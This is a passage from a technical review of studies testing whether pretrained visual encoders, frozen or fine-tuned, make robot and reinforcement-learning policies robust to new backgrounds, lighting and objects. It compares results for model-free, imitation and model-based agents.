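RRL, an earlier method that also puts a frozen ImageNet ResNet beneath a reward-trained policy, shows that frozen ImageNet weights are not enough. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt it on DrQ-v2, and with hard videos it scored 46 on Walker Walk, 29 on Cheetah Run and 154 on Walker Stand. Plain DrQ-v2, whose small encoder learns from scratch, scored 34, 23 and 151, so RRL's pretrained encoder helped very little in these tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute PIE-G's advantage over RRL to its choice of layer and updated normalization. Their description of the rebuilt RRL does not mention blended images, so augmentation may also explain part of the gap.

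There is also evidence that the encoder itself helps. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a toy brick, PIE-G trained without blended images and scored 199 in the training scene, while DrQ-v2 scored 204. When the arm's colour changed, PIE-G scored 122 and DrQ-v2 scored 29. When the platform's colour changed instead, they scored 96 and 1.5, and when both colours changed, they scored 44 and 0.8. Strong augmentation cannot account for this difference, although updated normalization and the larger network could. PIE-G was much less fragile than DrQ-v2, but it still lost 78% of its score when both colours changed.

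A cleaner test would use the same algorithm, blended images and normalization for both the pretrained encoder and an encoder trained from scratch. A frozen ResNet with random weights would also be a useful control, but Yuan and colleagues use one only to compare learning speed in the unaltered scene.

### A small network trained from scratch

*On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger case for learning from scratch. Two of the PIE-G researchers worked on the study, but it does not test PIE-G. It compares a baseline convolutional network of four to six layers, trained from scratch with small random image shifts, with three frozen encoders: R3M, an early version of MVP trained on about 700,000 frames, and PVR, which combines features from several layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with MoCo.

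The comparison covered 17 tasks and three ways of learning: behaviour cloning, DrQ-v2 and PPO, a model-free algorithm that improves its policy using only newly collected experience. In unaltered scenes, the small network was competitive with the frozen encoders in most settings, and no frozen encoder was consistently best. Random shifts made a large difference in behaviour cloning but little difference with PPO. In a simulated behaviour cloning task in which a robot hand turns a pen, they raised the small network's success from 22.0% to 74.8%, close to the best frozen encoder's 81.3%.

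Hansen and colleagues tested the trained agents on four DMControl tasks with recoloured scenes and with the easier video backgrounds. In both cloning and reinforcement learning, MVP and R3M were no more robust than the small network trained with random shifts alone. PVR, the only one of the three encoders pretrained with random colour changes, did better. Stronger augmentation during training also made the small network considerably more robust.

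The exact figures are for cloned policies, as percentages of a normalized score. In recoloured scenes, the small network scored 53.1 when trained with random colour changes and 39.3 when trained with blended images, while the best frozen encoder scored 37.2. With video backgrounds, the small network scored 33.0 with colour changes and 46.6 with blended images, while the best frozen encoder scored 9.2. Each augmentation worked better on the test it resembled, so much of this robustness may come from training on similar changes, and a background unlike anything in the augmented images could still cause failure.

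It is less clear whether augmentation can make up for a weakness in a frozen encoder. Hansen and colleagues added colour changes while training policies on frozen encoders and describe the approach as ineffective when presenting that experiment, but their conclusion says that strong augmentation in pretraining and policy learning consistently improves robustness. Augmentation could plausibly be ineffective when an encoder mixes background and task information in the same features, because the layers above it cannot separate them. The brick-reaching result suggests that this information is easier to separate in the features from PIE-G's early layers, but neither study tested this directly.

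These results conflict with PIE-G's less than they appear to, because the two papers augmented images differently. In their main comparison, Hansen and colleagues used frozen encoders with DrQ-v2 but without the random shifts that the small network kept. PIE-G used both shifts and blended images. Together, the two papers suggest that a frozen encoder can improve robustness when the layers, normalization and augmentation suit it, but that one taken off the shelf often does no better than a small network.

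In Hansen and colleagues' experiments on two simulated robot-hand tasks, behavior-cloned policies with a frozen R3M encoder succeeded 64.0% of the time. Fine-tuning the encoder raised this to 80.5% with random image shifts but lowered it to 55.5% without them. These rates were measured in the training scene, so they do not test PIE-G's finding that fine-tuning reduces robustness.

### New houses without strong augmentation

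Srivastava and colleagues' navigation tests avoid two of PIE-G's confounds. Their frozen encoders are vision transformers, which do not use batch normalization, and their policies train without augmented images. Each of the five agents compared here uses PPO to learn to reach one object in one simulated house over 300,000 steps. The researchers then change the house's appearance cumulatively, first adding clutter, new lighting and a new sky, then replacing objects, then repainting the walls, floors and ceilings. The floor plan and starting positions stay the same.

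Like the masked autoencoder MAE, I-JEPA hides part of the image, but it learns to predict the features of the missing region instead of its pixels. The table gives average success over five houses with five training runs in each.

| Encoder | Training house | Clutter, lighting and sky | New objects added | Surfaces repainted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 69% |
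| From scratch, with colour changes | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 63% |
| Frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 59% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 28% |

All five agents start with similar success, so absolute success and relative drop give the same ranking. DINOv2 helps a great deal, I-JEPA helps a little, and MAE ends up slightly worse than learning from scratch. The MAE and I-JEPA encoders have the same architecture, and Srivastava and colleagues treat them as differing only in pretraining objective. I-JEPA's advantage over MAE fits the guess that an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels keeps more of the scenery, but the advantage is not consistent across houses. In one house, new objects left the MAE agent at 0.79 and the I-JEPA agent at 0.22. DINOv2's advantage is harder to explain, because its network is larger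 and was trained on more images.

DINOv2's benefit also varied between houses. With every change applied, it raised success from 0.22 to 0.85 in one house, but in another it scored 0.78, against 0.79 for the agent trained from scratch. In the hardest house, DINOv2 reached only 0.22, against 0.04 from scratch. Each agent learned a single goal in a single house, so it may have memorized part of the route and used wall colours as landmarks. If so, some of the drop in success after repainting comes from losing a useful cue rather than from distraction.

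Random colour changes gave only a small and uncertain benefit when all the alterations were applied together. They alter brightness and hue but cannot imitate a new floor material, which may be why they helped more with lighting and sky than with surfaces. Frozen encoders also helped when only the goal object's appearance changed. Every agent with a frozen encoder had a success rate of 0.82 or above, while the success rate of the agent trained from scratch fell by more than a third. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that this agent had associated the goal with one particular model of the object.

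### What the encoder has already seen

The encoders discussed so far learned mostly from photographs and video unrelated to the task. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) instead trained 240 encoders on simulated images of the robot's own workspace, where a three-jointed finger touches or pushes a cube. These were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress each image into ten numbers and reconstruct it from them. The team then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them using SAC.

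The researchers trained the encoders on cubes in eight colours and the policies on only four of those, so they could test the policies separately on colours that only the encoder had been trained on and on colours new to both networks. Policies that earned more reward in training also did better on the colours familiar to the encoder, but training reward did not predict performance on colours new to both.

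The agents were still often robust. When a sphere in the colours used for policy training replaced the cube, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. With colours new to both networks, almost 70% of the policies still did. The team also ran 50 selected policies on the real robot without further training, and about 80% reached within 5 cm of green and blue cubes. Adding noise to the images during encoder training improved this transfer. The study compares pretrained encoders with one another but not with agents that learn from scratch, so it cannot show that pretraining caused the robustness. Its clearest tests also change the object rather than the background.

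Träuble and colleagues predicted which encoders would generalize by training a small network to estimate the cube's position and the joint angles from an encoder's features, then measuring its errors on images with unfamiliar colours. Encoders with small errors tended to produce policies that coped with similar changes, including on the real robot. Training this network takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to learn the reaching task. The test directly measures whether the features still carry the task state after the scene changes, which the training reward cannot show.

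Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the pretraining objective while keeping the network and pretraining data fixed. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on 10 million steps of play from 50 Atari video games, froze it, and trained new upper layers for each test game. Objectives that used only images or video helped on the familiar games, on new games of similar types, and on games with quite different rules. Objectives that used recorded rewards gave the best results on the 50 familiar games but lost most of their advantage on the others. An encoder trained to predict reward may keep mainly the information that matters in its training games.

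These agents practised on every test game, so the study measures how useful the features are for learning something new, not whether a finished policy survives a change of background. Kim and colleagues trained the upper layers with both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning, and compared how well each pretraining method did. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 on games the encoder had seen, but only 0.61 on similar new games and 0.63 on the most different ones. An encoder that does well in behaviour cloning is therefore likely, but not certain, to do well with reward-trained agents.

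## Comparisons of many encoders in imitation learning

Behaviour cloning makes it practical to compare many encoders, because every policy can learn from the same recorded demonstrations. Researchers freeze each encoder, train the same kind of policy head on its features, and test the policies in scenes with new lighting, textures or objects. Only the encoder changes, so any difference in performance too large to be chance comes from the encoders. PIE-G's comparison with SVEA lacked this control. Researchers still can't tell from this design alone which property of an encoder caused the difference when two encoders differ in several ways, as they usually do.

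### Early comparisons in unchanged scenes

Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, used behavior cloning to train policies on frozen encoders in four simulated domains, including house navigation and a kitchen with a robot arm. Every pretrained encoder did better than both a small network trained from scratch and a frozen network with random weights. Policies that combined features from several layers of one encoder matched or beat policies that read the simulator's exact state. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, reported similar gains for their encoder. Over 12 manipulation tasks with 5 to 100 demonstrations each, policies using it succeeded about 62% of the time, beating learning from scratch by more than 20% and CLIP by more than 10%.

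Both teams tested their policies in scenes like those in the demonstrations, changing only things like the position of the target object. Their results therefore show that pretrained encoders help a policy learn from little data, but not whether they help it cope with distractors. The size of the learning benefit also depends on the baseline, as Hansen and colleagues later showed with a small network trained with random image shifts.

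Nair and colleagues wanted R3M to produce compact features that leave out backgrounds, so they added a penalty during pretraining that pushes feature values towards zero. Average success fell from 62.4% to 59.4% without the penalty, but the backgrounds never changed, so this does not show that the encoder ignored them.

### Fifteen encoders in altered scenes

Burns and colleagues reused R3M's demonstrations and policy training but tested the policies in altered scenes. They used five tasks in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where an arm opens cabinets and turns knobs, and five in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as hammering a nail. For each of 15 encoders they trained 60 policies, one for each combination of ten tasks, two camera angles and three random seeds. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations and then ran in the training scene and in ten altered ones. Three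 of the altered scenes contained one, three or nine added household objects, and the rest had new lighting or textures.

The table lists the encoders. ViT-S and ViT-B are small and medium-sized vision transformers with about 22 million and 88 million weights, and ResNet-50 has about 23 million.

| Encoder | Network | Pretraining data | Objective | Changes to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
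| R3M | ResNet-50 | 4.3M video frames | Time order and descriptions | Crops |
| VIP | ResNet-50 | 4.3M video frames | Progress towards a goal | Crops |
| MVP | ViT-B | 4.5M frames and photographs | Masked autoencoding | None |
| MVP, early version | ViT-S | 0.7M frames | Masked autoencoding | None |
| MAE | ViT-S | 1.2M photographs | Masked autoencoding | Resizing, crops |
| DINO | ViT-S and ResNet-50 | 1.2M photographs | Matching altered copies | Crops, colour, blur |
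| MoCo-v3 | ViT-S, ViT-B and ResNet-50 | 1.2M photographs | Matching altered copies | Colour, blur, flips |
| Supervised | ViT-S and ResNet-50 | 1.2M photographs | Labels | Crops, flips |
| Supervised, stylized | ViT-S | 1.2M altered photographs | Labels | Crops, flips |
| CLIP | ViT-B | 400M captioned images | Matching captions | Crops |
| DINOv2 | ViT-S | 142M images | Matching and masking | Crops, colour, blur |

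R3M, VIP and the two versions of MVP were developed for robotics. In the training scenes, R3M and VIP clearly beat the standard ImageNet encoders, although R3M's developers had used these same tasks to evaluate it. R3M and VIP lost this advantage in the altered scenes, where Burns and colleagues report that the best of the four manipulation encoders ranked seventh of the 15. The success rate with the early version of MVP fell from 39.86% to 6.63%, a relative drop of 83%. On a real robot, Sharma and colleagues found that new lighting and added objects hurt MVP far more than they hurt CAIP.

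A small transformer trained with DINO on ImageNet did better than R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of visual change except added objects in Meta-World. Burns and colleagues point out that this test averages over different numbers of objects and so favours policies that start with high success. As they added more objects, several self-supervised transformers lost less success than R3M and VIP. R3M and VIP were trained on more than three times as many images as DINO, and on footage that looks more like robot tasks, but neither difference made them more robust.

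These results come from frozen encoders. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned some encoders in FrankaKitchen, using 25 demonstrations per task, and those designed for manipulation still did worse than the others. Freezing alone therefore does not explain their weakness.

### Architecture, augmentation and supervision

Six of the seven most robust encoders were transformers, but so were ten of all 15 encoders, and a random ranking would put six or more transformers in the top seven about 18% of the time. Pairs that differ mainly in architecture are more informative. The transformer was much more robust than the ResNet with DINO, and the two were about equal with MoCo-v3. The transformer was also much more robust in the supervised pair, but it had learned partly by imitating a larger network, whereas the ResNet learned from labels alone. Burns and colleagues conclude that transformers have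 a slight advantage, and the pairs do not support a stronger claim.

They also conclude that the choice of augmentations during pretraining matters more than whether people labelled the images. DINO and MoCo-v3 learned from recoloured and blurred photographs, and both did better in altered scenes than the masked autoencoders, which had seen only crops or unaltered images. Hansen and colleagues' result for PVR, which also learned from recoloured images, is consistent with this. But DINO and MoCo-v3 were also trained with a different objective from the masked autoencoders, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of augmentation from the effect of the objective.

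Two other results don't fit the augmentation explanation well. The supervised transformer was trained with only crops and flips as augmentations, but it was more robust than R3M and MVP. DINOv2 was trained with much the same augmentations as DINO and on over 100 times as many images, yet it did worse in both the training scenes and the altered ones. In Srivastava and colleagues' simulated houses, however, DINOv2 was by far the most robust encoder. Their DINOv2 network was probably larger, and their agents learned from reward, so a ranking from one set-up may not hold in the other.

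Parisi and colleagues seem to disagree about colour. They trained versions of MoCo with crops alone, with colour changes alone and with every augmentation. Colour changes alone gave worse policies in three of the four domains, and crops alone gave the best results on average. But they did not test those policies in changed scenes. An encoder that ignores colour may lose information that helps it find an object in a familiar kitchen, and gain an advantage only when the colours change. Neither team tested the crops-only encoder in altered scenes, which would settle the question.

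The two teams also disagree about whether training with labels produces better encoders. Parisi and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders were better on average than supervised ones. Burns and colleagues found that a transformer trained on labelled, stylized photographs, which are altered to make networks rely on shape instead of texture, beat a self-supervised masked autoencoder in both training and altered scenes. The disagreement is partly about which self-supervised encoder to use, because Parisi and colleagues' example was MoCo, not a masked autoencoder. Burns and colleagues also found that the best predictor of robustness among the transformers was the segmentation score, which measures how well an encoder's attention map overlaps the true outline of an object.

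### A real-robot trial

Burns and colleagues also compared two ViT-B encoders, MoCo-v3 and MVP, on ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two arms. They trained a policy with each encoder to pick up a screwdriver, using 50 human demonstrations filmed by four cameras. During testing, the screwdriver lay in new positions and the light came from a different direction. The MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in four of ten attempts and the MVP policy in none. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy usually found it but often gripped it badly.

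Each policy got only ten attempts, and if the two were equally good, one of them would still get all four successes about 9% of the time. The paper also gives no success rate for the original positions and lighting, so the MVP policy may have failed because it was fragile or because it never learned the task. The screwdriver's new position is not a distractor.

The encoders in this trial were probably not frozen. Burns and colleagues report that they changed the encoder's initialization and then followed the standard training procedure for ACT, the imitation method developed with ALOHA. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as end-to-end imitation learning, which suggests that the encoder's weights are trained with the rest of the policy. If so, the trial compares two starting points for fine-tuning and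 does not directly confirm the simulated results on frozen features.

### One visual factor at a time

Burns and colleagues did not include a policy trained from scratch, so their ranking shows which pretrained encoders are more robust, but not whether pretraining itself makes a policy more robust. Xie and colleagues did make that comparison in Factor World, their extension of Meta-World, where researchers can change 11 aspects of a scene separately. On three tasks, they compared a four-layer convolutional network trained from scratch with policies that used the ResNet-50 versions of R3M and CLIP. They changed seven factors, such as table texture, object texture and lighting, and sampled 100 new scenes for each.

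CLIP and R3M both did well in the training scenes but much worse in new ones. CLIP's generalization gap was similar to the small network's on most factors and smaller only for new object textures. R3M handled new distractor objects but generalized poorly to most other changes. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that DINO beat all the manipulation encoders on every test except added objects in Meta-World. Overall, pretraining on photographs or video made policies little more robust in the new scenes than training a small network from scratch.

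Varied demonstrations helped much more. Xie and colleagues spread a fixed number of demonstrations over 5, 20, 50 or 100 scenes. As the linear examples predict, the largest generalization gap shrank from 0.4 with five scenes to less than 0.1 with 100, although success in the training scenes fell slightly for some policies.

The same pattern held on their real robot. Only 35.2% of its demonstrations came from the setting in which they tested it, and the rest showed other skills, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained only on that 35.2% did about as well on the original tasks as one trained on all the demonstrations, but much worse in altered scenes. The additional robot data improved robustness, whereas R3M and CLIP had not helped much in simulation. That data included recorded actions as well as new images, so the benefit may not come from visual variety alone.

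To test whether variety was useful in itself, Xie and colleagues also trained on a random sample of the full dataset, with as many demonstrations as the first group. Under most changes, training on this sample worked about as well as training on the first group, even though the sample contained far fewer demonstrations of the tested skill. With new distractor objects it worked less well, with a success rate of 44.4% compared with 75.0% for the first group.

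Changing two factors at once was usually no harder than changing the more difficult one alone. In simulation, success for 16 of the 21 possible pairs was within 6% of success for the harder factor alone. On the real robot, success was 50.0% with new table patterns and new objects together and 52.8% with new patterns alone. This may not hold for agents trained with rewards, since success in Srivastava and colleagues' houses kept falling as the changes accumulated.

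New lighting had only a small effect on Xie and colleagues' robot, lowering success from 91.7% to 83.3%. In some real-robot tests, the camera corrects for much of the change before the encoder receives the image. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) dimmed a room by that factor, but automatic exposure limited the change in the average brightness of the front camera's image to 3%. Four policies showed no detectable loss of success, but they never received a dark image. Xie and colleagues' test was probably harder because they used coloured lamps that also cast new shadows, which automatic exposure cannot fully remove.

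### Changing only the pretraining data

Pretraining encoders identically on different images is a cleaner way to learn why they differ. Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) did this in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, using masked autoencoding to pretrain each encoder on a million images from one of five datasets. The datasets included Kinetics (YouTube clips of human actions), 100 Days of Hands (YouTube videos of people handling objects) and RoboNet (recordings of robots moving objects in bins). They then fine-tuned each encoder together with its policy, using at most 50 demonstrations per task, and tested the policies on 13 simulated tasks and three real ones.

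| Pretraining data | Average success, simulation | Average success, real robot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 69% | 44% ± 7.1 |
| ImageNet | 72% | 41% ± 7.1 |
| 100 Days of Hands | 67% | 38% ± 6.9 |
| RoboNet | 65% | 30% ± 7.0 |
| Ego4D | 74% | 28% ± 6.9 |
| None (from scratch) | 38% | 0% |

Pretraining on footage that resembles the robot's work did not give better encoders, as Burns and colleagues also found. Dasari and colleagues attribute the strong results of ImageNet, Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands to their varied and carefully selected images. Doubling the number of images in an even mixture of all five datasets did not improve performance on the real robot, but adding a million images from 100 Days of Hands to that mixture raised success from 41% to 60%. The gaps between individual datasets are uncertain. For example, ImageNet's lead over Ego4D is 13 points, with a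 standard error of about 10.

These tests measure generalization to new positions and objects rather than robustness to distractors. In the three real tasks, the robot stacked blocks in new positions, poured almonds from an unfamiliar cup into an unfamiliar bowl, and put a new object into a toaster. An encoder could do well on all three and still be sensitive to the background.

Across all the encoders Dasari and colleagues tested, success in simulation explained only 32% of the variation in success on the real robot. Ego4D was the best dataset in simulation and the worst on the real robot. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the policy head's units during training, improved block stacking on the real robot but often harmed it in simulation. Burns and colleagues' ranking comes almost entirely from simulation, so the order of their 15 encoders could be different on real robots.

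### What the shared design leaves open

Few pairs of encoders in Burns and colleagues' comparison differ in only one respect. MVP and the supervised ResNet-50, for example, differ in size, architecture, objective, data and augmentation. Even the early version of MVP and the MAE encoder, which share a network size and an objective, differ in their training images and in whether they were trained with crops. The ranking can help someone choose among these networks, but it can't show which factor made one of them robust.

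Using the same head for every encoder may also favour some of them, since an encoder that looks fragile with one head might do better with another. Nair and colleagues' head, whose training Burns and colleagues copied, begins with batch normalization, and Xie and colleagues placed the same kind of layer after R3M and CLIP. This layer rescales each feature according to how much it varies in the demonstrations, which removes the differences in scale that decided the matched-background example. But if a background feature barely varies in the demonstrations, the layer divides it by a very small number, and a new background can then push the feature far outside the range the policy learned from.

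All these policies were trained by behaviour cloning, and the ranking of encoders could change for agents trained from reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, compared 14 encoders and found that their performance depended heavily on how the policy was trained. They consider behaviour cloning one of the more consistent ways to evaluate encoders, which is why Burns and colleagues chose it. Nair and colleagues, who tested R3M only with cloned policies, warn that a good encoder for imitation may not be good for learning from reward.

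Finally, an average over many changes can hide which encoder suits which change. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trains policies to predict an encoder's features for a future image, and compares encoders in this role. On a benchmark with seven kinds of altered scene, policies trained to predict SigLIP2's features had the highest average success, at 76.2%, followed by a Qwen encoder at 75.6% and DINOv2 at 74.9%. These differences are tiny, but DINOv2 was best with sensor noise and new object layouts, while the Qwen encoder was best with new lighting and background textures. Because the encoders supply a training target instead of the policy's input, these results do not show which would work best as a frozen encoder.

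## Model-based learning: two studies that disagree

Model-based agents use their encoder to predict future states and rewards as well as to choose actions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two widely used algorithms, both turn each image into a latent state, a compact set of numbers that represents the current situation. A learned dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, without a new image, and another network predicts the reward. DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences that the dynamics model generates, and it also trains a decoder to reconstruct each observation from the latent state. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, and it uses its model at every step to compare many possible action sequences. In the standard versions of both, the encoder is a small convolutional network trained from scratch along with the rest of the agent.

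A distractor could do more harm in such a system than in a model-free one. According to *VIGOR* (2026), an unseen distractor moves the encoder's output away from anything the dynamics model has learned, and the error compounds because each state is predicted from the last. The decoder may add to the problem, since reconstructing an image requires keeping its irrelevant details. In the small experiments of *Contrastive World Models* (2026), a model without a decoder matched Dreamer in plain scenes and did much better in scenes with distractors or natural videos. These arguments suggest that model-based agents have the most to gain from an encoder that ignores backgrounds, but the first large comparison found no gain.

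### Frozen encoders on ten tasks

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a frozen pretrained encoder followed by one trainable linear layer into both algorithms. They tried CLIP, DINOv2, R3M, VIP, VC-1 and several other encoders, including networks trained to estimate depth or segment a scene. They also pretrained autoencoders on images from the control tasks, which should have given those encoders an advantage.

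Five of the ten tasks came from DMControl, four were robot-arm tasks seen through a wrist camera, and one involved picking up objects in simulated rooms. The scene's appearance varied during training. In DMControl, the background colour and the sizes of the body parts changed, and the agents trained on 80% of the colours and sizes and had their final test on the other 20%. The other tasks used the same split for cube colours, charger shapes or object arrangements. The team trained six DreamerV3 agents per encoder on nine of the tasks and four on the tenth. They ran TD-MPC2 only in DMControl, with fewer encoders.

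In most cases, agents with encoders trained from scratch learned at least as fast as those with frozen encoders. They also had the highest average score on the held-out appearances. The frozen encoders did worst in DMControl, and VC-1 was the only one that did well across domains. Even autoencoders trained on the tasks' own images did worse than encoders trained from scratch. The encoders trained from scratch did this with less visual detail, since they received images 64 or 128 pixels wide, while the frozen encoders started from images 256 pixels wide.

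Among the frozen encoders, transformers and networks pretrained on diverse data did best on held-out appearances. These two groups are nearly the same, since four of the five encoders with diverse data were transformers. CLIP's ResNet did about as well as its transformer, which favours data as the explanation. In a separate test, using only the first third of VC-1's layers lowered performance sharply, whereas PIE-G worked best with features from early layers of a ResNet.

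To explain the overall result, Schneider and colleagues trained agents on one more DMControl task, Pendulum Swingup, and measured their models' errors on 200 recorded trajectories. Errors in predicting the next latent state correlated only weakly with each encoder's performance on the main tasks (−0.22). Errors in predicting the reward correlated more strongly (−0.66). They suggest that because pretraining objectives almost never involve reward, the features may lack what a reward model needs, while an encoder trained from scratch learns partly from the reward itself. They add that model-based learning has separate objectives for an accurate model and a good policy, which may make it harder to adapt to fixed features.

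This evidence is suggestive but thin. It comes from a single task, and one encoder, trained for segmentation, performed poorly despite predicting rewards well. Reward error also explains general skill better than robustness, because the analysis does not show whether reward predictions get worse when the colours change. An encoder trained using rewards could even be more fragile in a new scene. In Kim and colleagues' Atari experiments, objectives that used recorded rewards lost most of their advantage outside the games used for pretraining.

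### A table the agent had never seen

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, thought these tests were too mild. Schneider and colleagues' agents had trained with many colours, so they were already used to colour changes when tested on a new one. Jones and colleagues define a hard shift as a change in something that stayed constant throughout training.

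They worked only with DreamerV3 and replaced its convolutional encoder with a small DINOv2 or a medium-sized CLIP transformer. They used each pretrained encoder frozen, with only the last quarter of its layers fine-tuned, and with all layers fine-tuned. They trained each of the seven agents, including the one trained from scratch, three times.

In the first environment, a simulated arm picks up a household object and carries it to a marked point. The mild test used unfamiliar objects and placed them in a ring just outside the training area. The results matched those of Schneider and colleagues: the scratch agent had a higher return than the agents with pretrained encoders in both training and the mild test. All the agents coped well with the mild test, losing 4.7% of their return on average. The hard test kept the same changes and also replaced the light wooden table with a darker one.

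The second environment is a simulated motorway in which the agent drives among 40 other cars. Agents trained in bright, mostly sunny weather. The weak shift added cloud, fog and rain, and the strong shift added darkness and heavier fog. The table gives the share of training return that agents lost in the hard tests.

| Change never seen in training | Encoder trained from scratch | Most robust pretrained encoder |
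|---|---|---|
| Darker table | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
| Weak weather shift | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Strong weather shift | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

A loss can exceed 100% because a random policy scores zero on the normalized scale. On the dark table the scratch agent did worse than random, and the arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. The fully fine-tuned agents failed in the same way. In driving they kept a substantial return under the weak shift but collapsed under the strong one. Jones and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning let the encoder learn cues from the table's texture, and they link the agents' fragility to the loss of pretrained features.

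Partial fine-tuning gave the highest return under the hardest shift in three of the four combinations of encoder and environment. In driving, frozen DINOv2 did better than its partially fine-tuned version. Frozen CLIP started from a much lower return than the other driving agents, so freezing is not a safe default for every encoder.

Fine-tuning did not noticeably speed up learning, which counts against the idea that fixed features slow model-based agents down. But Jones and colleagues had little chance of detecting a difference with their two-sided permutation test. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, however much the agents differ.

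### Varied and constant distractors

Jones and colleagues' explanation for the disagreement follows from the linear example with a constant background. In that example, the background feature $b$ was the same in every demonstration, so the fitted policy gave it a weight $w_b$ and went wrong when $b$ changed. If $b$ instead takes many values during training, unrelated to the action, an exact fit requires $w_b = 0$, and a new background cannot affect the action however strongly the encoder represents it. When $b$ is constant, the data do not determine its weight, and the error depends on how much the encoder's features change with the background.

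On this account, a pretrained encoder can improve robustness mainly when a distractor stays constant during training, and only if the encoder's features respond less to that distractor than features learned from scratch do. Jones and colleagues' plots of latent states are consistent with the second condition. The scratch agent's states for the old and new tables formed separate clusters, while the states for the two tables overlapped considerably in the frozen and partly fine-tuned agents.

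The best evidence for this explanation is that the ranking reversed between the mild and hard tests for the same trained agents. Differences between the two studies in network size or training cannot account for the reversal. But the mild test changed objects and positions, while the hard test also changed a surface. As Jones and colleagues point out, convolutional networks handle a moved object easily because they apply the same filters everywhere in the image. A cleaner experiment, which neither team ran, would train some agents on one table and others on many, then test all of them on the same new table.

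The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The figures for the pretrained agents are the smallest losses among six candidates and come from two different configurations, so they probably make pretrained encoders look slightly better than they are. The tabletop result comes from a single new texture, and another could have produced a much larger or smaller gap. Srivastava and colleagues repainted each of their five simulated houses once and found that the average success of all their agents fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. Fog and darkness also hide other cars, so the weather changes are not pure distractors, and even an ideal driver might lose some return.

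The houses in Srivastava and colleagues' study provide an independent test, since the surfaces, lighting and objects never varied during training. Besides the model-free agents, the researchers trained three model-based agents, with five runs in each house. The table shows average success as the changes accumulate.

| Agent | Training house | Clutter, lighting and sky | New objects added | Surfaces repainted | Relative drop |
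|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 48% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 16% |
| DreamerV3, from scratch | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 13% |

The two TD-MPC2 agents support Jones and colleagues' explanation. Their success rates were level at the start, but with every change applied, the agent with the frozen encoder reached 0.50 against the other's 0.12 in the hardest house, and 0.99 against 0.92 in the easiest. The agents also differed in image resolution and in the number of frames they received, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference. The DreamerV3 result fits less well, because this agent lost little without any pretraining. That result is hard to interpret, however, since five of the agent's 25 runs never learned the training house, and its average success rose as the researchers made the house less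 familiar.

With frozen DINOv2 features, TD-MPC2 also had much higher final success than the model-free agent (0.83 against 0.66), although the features raised the model-free agent's final success slightly more (by 0.37, against 0.32 for TD-MPC2). If errors compounding over predicted steps were the main problem, TD-MPC2 should have done worse. The two agents differ in learning algorithm and trainable size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning, but it provides no evidence that planning makes a frozen encoder more fragile.

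Srivastava and colleagues list three differences that could explain why their result conflicts with Schneider and colleagues'. Schneider and colleagues varied the factors during training, used simulated scenes that look less like the indoor imagery of the houses, and passed the frozen features through only one linear layer. They had already tested the linear layer in part, by replacing it with several nonlinear layers on a handful of tasks, and found negligible differences, but only for VC-1. The type of scene seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jones and colleagues' tabletop task also used realistic household objects and still favoured the scratch agent until the table changed.

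Fourth, the studies used different forms of DINOv2 features. Schneider and colleagues gave the agent one vector per image, whereas Jones and colleagues used patch features, which retain information about where things are in the image. This difference could have affected task performance as well as robustness.

### Planning on frozen patch features

The importance of patch features is clearest in a system that plans directly on them. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, trained a transformer to predict how DINOv2's patch features change when a robot acts. The encoder stays frozen, and training uses recorded trajectories without rewards or expert demonstrations. Writing $z_t$ for the patch features of the image at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $p$ for the predictor, the objective is to minimize

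$$\big\| p(z_{t-H:t},\, a_{t-H:t}) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2,$$

where $H$ is the number of earlier frames the model considers. To act, the system takes an image of the desired outcome, with features $z_g$, and searches for the action sequence whose predicted final features $\hat z_T$ make $\|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$ smallest. The search samples many sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats.

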